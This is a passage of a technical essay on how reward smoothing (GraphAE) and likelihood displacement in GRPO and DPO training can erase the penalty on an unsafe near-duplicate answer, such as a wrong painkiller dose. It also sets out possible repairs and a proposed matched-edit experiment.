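With smoothing, the overdose answer becomes slightly more likely even though its advantage is still negative. The model learns to avoid rambling faster than it learns the right dose. So the sign of an answer's advantage doesn't determine whether training makes that answer more likely.

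This may correct itself later. As the rambling replies disappear, more groups will consist entirely of near-duplicates, and standardisation restores the full penalty in those groups. Methods that don't divide by the standard deviation lack this correction.

A real model doesn't store its choices separately either. The text after the dose may be the same in all six answers, even though the dose in the overdose answer has an extra zero. The model's internal states will probably be similar after the correct dose and the wrong one, so training on the safe answers' ending should also make that ending more likely after a wrong dose.

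### A right answer among wrong near-duplicates

If the model usually gets the dose wrong, the danger reverses, and smoothing can make the safe answer less likely. In the earlier group with five overdose answers, one safe answer and two decent unrelated replies, the push on the shared opening is −2.24 without smoothing and −3.36 with it. Training therefore makes that opening less likely, which makes the only right dose in that wording harder to reach. In the two-choice model, plain GRPO raises the probability of the safe answer from 12.5 to 13.8 per cent, while smoothing lowers it to 12.0.

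Plain GRPO can fail this way too. Sullivan and Koller had GPT-2, a small language model, take four left or right turns through a branching tree. One target path earned a reward of 1. In one version of the task, every other path with the same first turn earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. The model found the target path early in training but then abandoned it. Over the last 50 steps of five training runs, it never took that path.

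Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share the text up to that token. (Their λ is unrelated to smoothing strength.) It raised the target path's frequency from zero to 75 per cent. It also raised the average score on five maths benchmarks in three of four comparisons with GRPO.

Combining this remedy with smoothing could be risky, though. If the five safe answers in the first painkiller group are identical, λ-GRPO counts them as one at the edited token. The push on the unsafe token then depends mostly on the overdose answer's own advantage, which smoothing has nearly removed. Smoothing would therefore reduce the push from −1.46 to −0.18, leaving 12 per cent of it instead of 32.

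*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead generates several continuations from the same partial answer. It leaves the shared text out of the part of the loss computed on them, so the credit goes only to the text that differs.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

Near-duplicates can interfere with each other even without reward sharing. Most of the evidence comes from DPO, which trains a model to widen the preferred answer's lead in probability over the dispreferred one. That lead can grow while both probabilities fall. For example, if the preferred answer drops from 10 to 5 per cent and the dispreferred one from 5 to 1 per cent, the lead grows from twofold to fivefold. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be just as good or much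 worse.

The first demonstration of the effect used one-word answers to a single prompt. Training the OLMo-1B model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A model chooses a word by comparing its hidden state with a stored vector for each possible token. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between those two vectors. Whatever the vectors have in common cancels out, and the remaining direction may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

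For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. If the two sums are equally long, the score can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero when they are identical. A near-duplicate pair should therefore score close to the maximum for pairs of its length.

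They tested the score by training models on sets of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The preferred answers' probability rose in the lowest-scoring sets and fell further as scores increased. Two simpler measures failed to predict the effect: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and a measure that multiplied the answers' last hidden states together. GraphAE also uses the last hidden state, though from the reward model. Two answers that are close in its graph are therefore not necessarily a pair that causes displacement.

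### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two answers to every request in a harmful set, and labelled refusals as preferred. For over 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to pick the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

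Although the only aim was to make the models refuse, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out requests were similar. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. It also raised refusals more than adding a term that rewards imitating the preferred answer did. But such a filter would tend to discard near-duplicate pairs, including those that could teach a model to notice a wrong dose.

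This experiment points to a closely related risk, but it did not test small edits. Most of its pairs contrasted two acceptable refusals, whereas a safe answer and one that gives an overdose differ in a way that matters. The two refusals could also be worded quite differently.

Researchers don't agree on a single cause of displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists similar answer pairs, the model's earlier fine-tuning, limited model capacity and the "squeezing effect" among the proposed explanations. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes squeezing to badly applied training that lowers the probability of certain answers, which can concentrate probability on answers that were already likely.

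Displacement may also come from a small part of an answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of it to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and reduces it by adding a penalty to the training objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead introduces a new objective, SquaredPO. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO severely reduced the probability of many preferred summaries after one pass through the data, while SquaredPO limited the drop.

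### The same problem in GRPO

GRPO also makes some answers less likely, and *TACO* (2026) points out that this penalises a correct early tool call whenever a later call spoils the answer.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured what this does to correct answers. They took maths questions for which a model had written both right and wrong answers, applied a single GRPO update for each question, and checked how the probability of the right answers had changed, resetting the model between questions. For some questions, the right answers became less likely or barely became more likely, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement.

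Removing all negative advantages usually made the right answers gain much more. The smallest gains under normal GRPO came from questions where a penalized answer was nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format. This fits the paper's theory that penalizing a wrong answer harms the right ones more when the two have similar hidden states.

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), estimates how much penalising each token of a wrong answer would harm the right answers, and reduces the penalty on the tokens where that harm is greatest. These tokens were often part of correct reasoning. NTHR raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.9 to 36.3 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 41.1 to 41.9 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model.

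This approach looks promising for a wrong dose. The text before the extra zero also supports the safe answers, so NTHR should reduce the penalty there. At the zero, the safe and unsafe answers require opposite changes to the same choice, which should help that token keep its penalty. But NTHR uses right answers as its reference, so it depends on rewards that correctly separate right from wrong.

Displacement can also build up until training collapses. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that search for information before they answer. After 140 training steps, about 60 per cent of the wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. GRPO penalised those good searches along with the wrong answers that followed.

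Correct attempts were already becoming less likely while the reward was still rising. After about 120 steps the decline accelerated, and a single update made the correct attempts less likely for more than half of the questions tested. The researchers call this a "death spiral", in which updates from wrong attempts do more damage as correct attempts become less likely. Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models they trained.

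The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes one of the model's actions less likely, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. LLDS raised the average share of correct answers from 35 to 48 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, a variant that protects the final answer less strongly raised the share from 31 to 44 per cent. Both comparisons are with the best version of the GRPO model from before its collapse.

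However, LLDS protects every attempt whose advantage is zero or higher. In the painkiller group with the narrower bandwidth, smoothing gives the overdose answer an advantage of +0.09. If a developer combined the two methods, LLDS would help preserve the overdose answer.

### Would a softer contrast help?

One possible argument for smoothing is that it could reduce displacement, in which training moves probability towards a third, unintended token. In the group with six near-duplicates, smoothing reduces the difference between the safe and unsafe advantages from 2.36 to 0.76. Training then makes a smaller update along the difference between the two tokens, so it should cause less displacement. But the model also learns which dose is right from the difference in advantages, so smoothing weakens that training signal by the same factor.

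With standardisation, smoothing can also strengthen the contrast between the near-duplicates and the rest of the group. When most of the near-duplicates are wrong, it increases the downward push on wording they share with the safe answer. Smoothing could then worsen displacement as well as weaken the training signal about the edit.

The closest tests don't settle the trade-off. When Deng, Ren and colleagues removed all negative advantages, the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model scored 1.3 points lower on average than with normal GRPO, even though right answers often gained more probability in the single-update tests. So the model seems to learn something useful from penalties despite their side effects. But removing every penalty is a much cruder change than narrowing the gap between similar answers, and the benchmarks didn't include safety.

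Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that DPO worked worse on pairs whose two answers had similar quality ratings. They therefore dropped the contrast between answers only for the pairs with the smallest rating gaps, and trained the model to imitate the preferred answer instead. Their method, MixDPO, outperformed ordinary DPO on three benchmarks of general answer quality.

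A small edit can still produce a large rating gap. If the raters noticed the extra zero, the safe and overdose answers should have very different ratings, and MixDPO would keep the contrast between them. If they missed it, the gap could be small, and the model would imitate whichever answer scored slightly higher, which might be the overdose.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reward smoothing reduces displacement, or whether any such benefit outweighs the weaker training signal about a small edit. Li and colleagues didn't report how GraphAE changed the probabilities of individual answers. A researcher could study this without a full training run by using the single-update measurement from Deng, Ren and colleagues. They would take groups that contain safe answers and unsafe near-duplicates, apply one update with smoothing and one without, and compare how the probability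 of each answer changes.

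## Ways to keep the edit visible

When one answer scores far below several near-copies, GraphAE can't distinguish a reward model error from a real harm that the reward model detected. That requires information beyond the rewards and the graph.

One of Li and colleagues' case studies is a first-person story about a woman with schizophrenia whose illusions seem real. GraphAE raised the story's score from 0.763 to 1.151, closer to its nearest neighbour's 1.296. As with the startup answer, it is unclear whether the original low score was a mistake. The reward model could have scored the story low because of one careless line about the illness.

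The further an answer scores below its neighbours, the more likely it is to contain a harmful edit. Suppose that the chance difference between a near-duplicate's score and its neighbours' scores has a standard deviation of one point, and that one near-duplicate in 100 contains a harmful edit, which lowers its score by two points. An answer two points below its neighbours then has only about a 7 per cent chance of being harmful, so averaging is usually right. If harmful edits instead lower scores by four points, an answer four points below has a 97 per cent chance of being harmful. These figures assume that very large scoring errors are rare. GraphAE doesn't use this information, because it shrinks a four-point gap by the same factor as a two-point gap.

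### Penalising absolute differences

GraphAE penalises the squared difference between neighbours' rewards, so the pull between two neighbours grows with the gap between them. An alternative from statistics penalises the absolute difference, |xᵢ − xⱼ|, which makes the pull constant. A large gap then shrinks by a fixed amount, and a small one closes completely.

In *Trend Filtering on Graphs*, Wang, Sharpnack and colleagues (2014) developed this idea into a family of methods called graph trend filtering. They tested one version on 402 neighbouring census areas in Pennsylvania, using an artificial signal with two sharp peaks and added noise. Trend filtering kept the peaks and smoothed the areas around them. Squared-difference smoothing of the same overall complexity flattened the peaks, and weakening it enough for the peaks to begin to show left too much noise elsewhere.

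*Total Variation Classes Beyond 1d* (Sadhanala, Wang and Tibshirani, 2016) proves that this limitation applies to every linear smoother, meaning any method that, like GraphAE's formula, multiplies the measurements by a fixed matrix. On large grids, no linear smoother can match absolute-difference smoothing for signals that are flat in some places and jump in others. On a standard test photograph, absolute-difference smoothing had about 35 per cent less error.

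A group of eight answers is very different from a photograph, though. Suppose six near-duplicates all have edge weight w to one another, and the overdose answer scores 0 while the five safe ones score 1. By symmetry, the safe answers share a new reward a, and the overdose answer gets b. The absolute version of GraphAE's objective is then

b² + 5(1 − a)² + 5λw(a − b)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives b = 2.5λw and a = 1 − 0.5λw. The gap between them is therefore 1 − 3λw until λw reaches 1/3, and zero for any larger λw. With squared differences, the gap is 1/(1 + 6λw), which never reaches zero.

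| λw | Gap left, absolute differences | Gap left, squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 or more | 0 | 0.33 or less |

The fairest comparison is at λw = 1/6, where both versions halve a one-point gap. Absolute differences shrink a three-point gap to 2.5 points, and squared differences shrink it to 1.5. Absolute differences erase a 0.4-point gap, while squared differences leave 0.2 points. With absolute differences, an unsafe edit therefore stays visible if the reward model penalises it heavily but disappears if the penalty is light.

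Complete erasure is worse than shrinking because standardisation can't undo it. With λ = 1 and the median bandwidth, λw is about 0.61. If the group also contains two weak replies, the overdose answer gets an advantage of +0.58, the same as the safe answers. Its advantage is −0.08 under GraphAE and −1.59 without smoothing. In a group of seven safe answers and one overdose answer, all eight rewards become equal and the model learns nothing.

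The theory has the same blind spot. Sadhanala and colleagues also tried a signal with a single non-zero value, which is the closest match to a lone unsafe answer. If the spike's height stays fixed as the grid grows, the error from absolute-difference smoothing shrinks at about the same rate as the error from replacing every value with the overall average. The error is averaged over all points, so losing one spike hardly changes it.

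Varma, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Vector-Valued Graph Trend Filtering with Non-Convex Penalties*, reduced the shrinking of large gaps with two penalties, SCAD and MCP. Both behave like the absolute difference for small gaps but level off for large ones, so they stop shrinking a gap once it passes a certain size. A heavily penalised overdose could then keep its whole penalty, but so could an equally large scoring error, and a lightly penalised overdose would still be smoothed away. These objectives can also have several local minima, so the result may depend on where the calculation starts.

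No published work appears to have applied any of these penalties to language-model rewards. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses squared differences for a related purpose, to keep a reward model's scores similar from one token to the next. The penalty is the same for every token, and the paper acknowledges that this may reduce accuracy on tokens that carry important information. That loss could affect the digit that makes a dose dangerous.

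### Cutting edges or making them negative

If we knew which answers were unsafe, we could remove their edges to the safe ones. The overdose answer would then keep its reward of 0 and its full advantage of −1.59. If we removed only one of its five edges, the gap rule predicts that the gap between the overdose answer and that safe answer would rise only from 22 to 29 per cent of its original size, because the other safe answers still connect them. Removing four of the five would give the overdose answer an advantage of −1.03, so a check that misses one edge could still be useful.

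A negative edge weight goes further by pushing two rewards apart. For an isolated pair with weight −v and an original gap g, GraphAE's equations give

new gap = g / (1 − 2λv)

At λv = 0.25 the gap doubles, and as λv approaches 0.5 it grows without limit. Above 0.5 the objective has no minimum, because moving the rewards further apart always lowers it. A program that only solves the equations would still return a wrong answer. For example, at λv = 0.9 the new gap is −1.25g, which ranks the unsafe answer above the safe one.

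Cheung, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Graph Classifier Learning with Negative Edge Weights*, describe the same failure in a three-node graph, where the smoothness penalty is lowest when one value is infinite and its neighbour is minus infinity. They fix it by adding to the graph Laplacian the smallest correction that keeps the penalty from going below zero. Their classifier then outperformed earlier ones that used only positive edges.

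Another fix is the signed Laplacian, which *Learning Laplacian Forms for Graph Signal Processing via the Deformed Laplacian* (2026) describes. It replaces the penalty on a negative edge with v(xᵢ + xⱼ)², which can't fall below zero. Cheung and colleagues object that this only encourages opposite signs, so two tiny values on either side of zero satisfy it even though they barely differ. The new penalty also depends on where zero is, which is arbitrary for a reward model, so we would have to subtract the group's mean first. If we do that for the group of six near-duplicates and two weak replies, and make all five edges between the overdose answer and the safe ones negative, the overdose answer's advantage is −1.24.

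Signed graphs are easiest to handle when they are balanced, meaning that the nodes form two camps with positive edges inside each camp and negative edges between them. *Efficient Learning of Balanced Signed Graphs via Sparse Linear Programming* (Yokota, Higashi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate, and shows that ordinary smoothing tools work on balanced graphs after a simple change of sign. Safe and unsafe answers would form two camps, but answers with different doses might not. If three answers recommend 40, 400 and 4,000 milligrams, each disagrees with the other two, so two camps are not enough.

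None of these papers smooths rewards. As with Yan and colleagues' signed graph network, the signs would also have to come from something other than the similarity of the answers.

### Asking a judge about each pair

A model that takes both answers as input together could determine which edges to cut or make negative. One option is an entailment model, like the one Frias tried, which treats two texts as having the same meaning if each follows from the other.

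*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested several such methods on 373 small edits to Quebec statutes. Each edit reversed or changed the legal effect, for example by replacing "must" with "may", but on average 93 per cent of the words stayed the same. Baral measured how far each edit moved a method's score, as a share of the gap between its scores for identical and unrelated sentences. The edits moved the scores of seven embedding-based methods by only 2 to 4 per cent of that gap, compared with 37 per cent for a language-model judge and 67 per cent for two-way entailment.

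We can see how this would affect reward sharing by using these scores as the edge weights between the overdose answer and the five safe ones, with λ = 1 and no edges to the two weak replies.

| Source of the edge weight | Weight | Gap left | Overdose answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.97 | 15% | +0.13 |
| Language-model judge | 0.63 | 21% | −0.06 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.33 | 34% | −0.41 |
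| Edge removed | 0 | 100% | −1.59 |

Even with the best of the three scores, most of the penalty disappears because five moderate connections add up to a strong one. A judge would therefore keep the edit more visible by giving a yes-or-no verdict that removes the connection.

The judge's instructions also matter. Baral's judge followed a rubric that deducted one point out of ten for each legal error, so a single reversal lowered the score only slightly, and the altered clauses averaged 6.69. When prompts were compared, a bare instruction without the list of error types moved the score by 69 per cent of the range, compared with 42 per cent for the full rubric. The judge also gave 4.72 when "must" became "may" but 8.02 when "may" became "must", although both edits change the law.

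LexFlip probably makes entailment models look better than they are. The models' training data contains many negations and changes from "all" to "some", so they may have learned to react to the form of such edits. Baral acknowledges this and notes that the test has no harmless paraphrases for comparison. When Frias included faithful rewrites, an entailment model did little better than guessing on held-out texts.

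Two good, long answers to a medical question rarely entail each other, because each mentions something the other omits. A strict entailment test would then remove nearly every edge, leaving plain GRPO. The judge needs a narrower question, such as whether the answers differ in any detail that would change what a reader can safely do.

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Heterophilic Graphs* (2024) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of nodes with known labels, then uses the model to predict whether other pairs share a label. Doing the same for answers would require a collection of near-duplicate answers labelled safe or unsafe. No published method appears to set the edges of a reward graph this way.

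The number of pairs to check is a smaller obstacle. A group of 64 answers has 2,016 pairs, but only pairs of similar answers need checking, because dissimilar answers share little reward.

### A separate safety check

A developer can also leave the graph unchanged and apply a safety score after smoothing. A safety penalty applied before smoothing would be spread over the neighbours like any other difference in reward. In the group with two weak replies, GraphAE raises the overdose answer's reward to 0.65. If a safety check then sets that reward back to 0, the answer's advantage becomes −1.64, slightly more negative than the −1.59 it had without smoothing.

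Some GRPO methods already use a similar rule for correctness, as RoAR does when it withholds its agreement bonus from wrong answers. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) gives a model +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adds a bonus for reasoning that follows known facts only when the answer is right. This prevents a close resemblance from compensating for a failed check, although the design was not a safety measure.

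A veto's reliability depends on the check that triggers it. Suppose one answer in 100 is unsafe, and the check catches 90 per cent of unsafe answers but also flags 5 per cent of safe ones. About 85 per cent of the vetoed answers would be safe. A group of eight safe answers would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If one answer is vetoed and the other seven have equal rewards, the vetoed answer gets the maximum penalty, −2.65.

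Random false alarms do limited damage because they penalize different wording each time, while correct vetoes keep penalizing the same mistake. Systematic false alarms are worse, because if the check tends to flag any answer that states a dose, the model will learn to stop giving doses, including correct ones. Scaling the subtraction by the check's confidence would reduce the damage from both kinds, but it would also weaken the penalty for a real overdose.

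*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) addresses noisy rewards in general. It proves that GRPO with noiseless rewards improves on the starting model at every step, then studies how noise affects this guarantee and how to correct for it. A correction based on known error rates can make the training signal right on average, but it can't identify which flagged answers are really unsafe. A developer who relies on a veto therefore still needs an accurate check.

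The check also needs evidence that the reward model lacks, such as a table of maximum doses. A check that relies on the reward model's hidden states will probably miss the same errors.

### Trusting confident scores more

Perhaps the reward model could output a confidence estimate with each score. Averaging could then correct the low-confidence scores and leave the others unchanged.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed a reward model that predicts a range for each answer's reward. They use labelled examples that the model was not trained on to adjust the ranges, so that about 90 per cent contain the true value. The width of a range gives a noise variance nᵢ for that answer. Subtracting the group's average noise from the variance of its rewards gives an estimate of the real variation, s². The advantage becomes

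Aᵢ = [s² / (s² + nᵢ)] × (rᵢ − mean) / s

An answer whose noise equals the real variation keeps half its advantage, and one with three times as much noise keeps a quarter.

Although this method doesn't average over neighbours, we can apply its idea to GraphAE by multiplying each term (xᵢ − rᵢ)² by a confidence weight. In the group of six near-duplicates and two weak replies, suppose every weight is 1 except the overdose answer's. If that weight is 10, the answer's advantage is −1.40, so it keeps most of its penalty. If the weight is 0.1, the advantage is +0.50, and training encourages the overdose answer.

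This works only if the reward model is confident about rare, dangerous details, and it may not be. Pan and colleagues designed their ranges to widen for unusual answers, for which the model has few examples. A wrong dose in otherwise excellent advice could be one of these, and their method would then shrink the penalty because the mistake is rare.

Their reported experiments test only the reward model's predictions. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the predictions explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in harm severity for the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges, compared with 95.5 per cent for the best alternative. They leave broader tests of training a language model with these advantages to future work.

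*SEED-GRPO* (2025) measures uncertainty for the whole question instead. It groups the answers by meaning, calculates how evenly they spread over the groups (their semantic entropy), and makes smaller updates when the entropy is higher. For the painkiller question, counting every answer equally, the entropy is 0.56 if all six near-duplicates are grouped together and 0.90 if the overdose answer is correctly separated. The model therefore learns less from this question when the grouping is correct.

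A cruder safeguard lets smoothing lower a reward but never raise it, and needs no estimate of uncertainty. The overdose answer then keeps its score of 0 while the safe answers fall to 0.87, which gives the overdose answer an advantage of −1.64, the same as under the veto. This rule also fails to distinguish noise from harm, because it treats every lone low score as harm. A good answer that scores low by chance therefore stays penalised. That may be the better mistake for medical advice, but nobody appears to have tested how much of GraphAE's benefit would remain.

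### A test with matched edits

To measure all of this directly, researchers could start with ordinary questions whose answers contain a detail that matters, such as a dose, a time limit, a warning or a side of the body. For each question, they would edit a correct answer in two ways, one harmless and one unsafe, keeping the word overlap with the original equal. For example, "400 milligrams" could become "0.4 grams", which is the same dose, or "4 grams", which is ten times as much. The overlap is equal because both edits replace one number and one unit.

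Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why the harmless version is needed. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, a language model changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed the answer in 14.1 per cent of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They recommend paraphrases that change the same fraction of tokens as the edit under study, to within half a percentage point where possible.

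The design should also include a safe and an unsafe answer in completely different wording, making it a 2×2 comparison like Frias's. Without these answers, a method that reacts only to wording could appear to detect harm.

The first stage requires no training. The researchers insert the edited answers into groups that the model has sampled, varying how many near-duplicates and weak replies each group contains. For every pair they record:

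- the reward gap and edge weight before smoothing
- the reward gap after smoothing
- both answers' advantages before and after, with and without division by the standard deviation

The researchers then compare the share of the gap that survives for unsafe edits with the share that survives for harmless ones. The gap between the original answer and its harmless version is mostly noise, so a good method would shrink it and leave the unsafe gap alone. If both shares are about equal, the method doesn't separate noise from harm. They should add up the gaps before calculating the shares, because many harmless gaps will be close to zero. They should also report separately the pairs where the reward model did not penalize the unsafe version.

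In the second stage, they train models with plain GRPO, with GraphAE and with GraphAE plus each repair. A pretrained model may almost never write the unsafe version, so they could first fine-tune a copy to produce it at a known rate, say 5 per cent, and start every run from that copy. All runs need the same prompts and reward model, and each method needs several random seeds. Comparing the models both after the same number of steps and at the same distance from the starting copy would help rule out that one method simply changes the model faster.

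The main outcome to measure is how often each trained model gives the unsafe version, on both the training questions and new ones. Telling a 2 per cent rate from a 3 per cent rate takes about 3,800 answers per method, and more if answers to the same question tend to share mistakes. The researchers should also measure the probability of the unsafe token given the shared text before it. This takes far fewer samples and separates learning the right dose from learning to use the wording that contains it. Yang and colleagues likewise found that comparing probabilities for each item detected effects far better than counting changed answers.

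People who don't know which model wrote an answer should check its details, and should check medical details with a pharmacist or doctor. Different authors should write the edits for the final test, because two of Frias's repairs failed only on separately written texts. The researchers should also keep near-duplicates in the training data, so they can't use a similarity filter like the one Razin and colleagues used against displacement.
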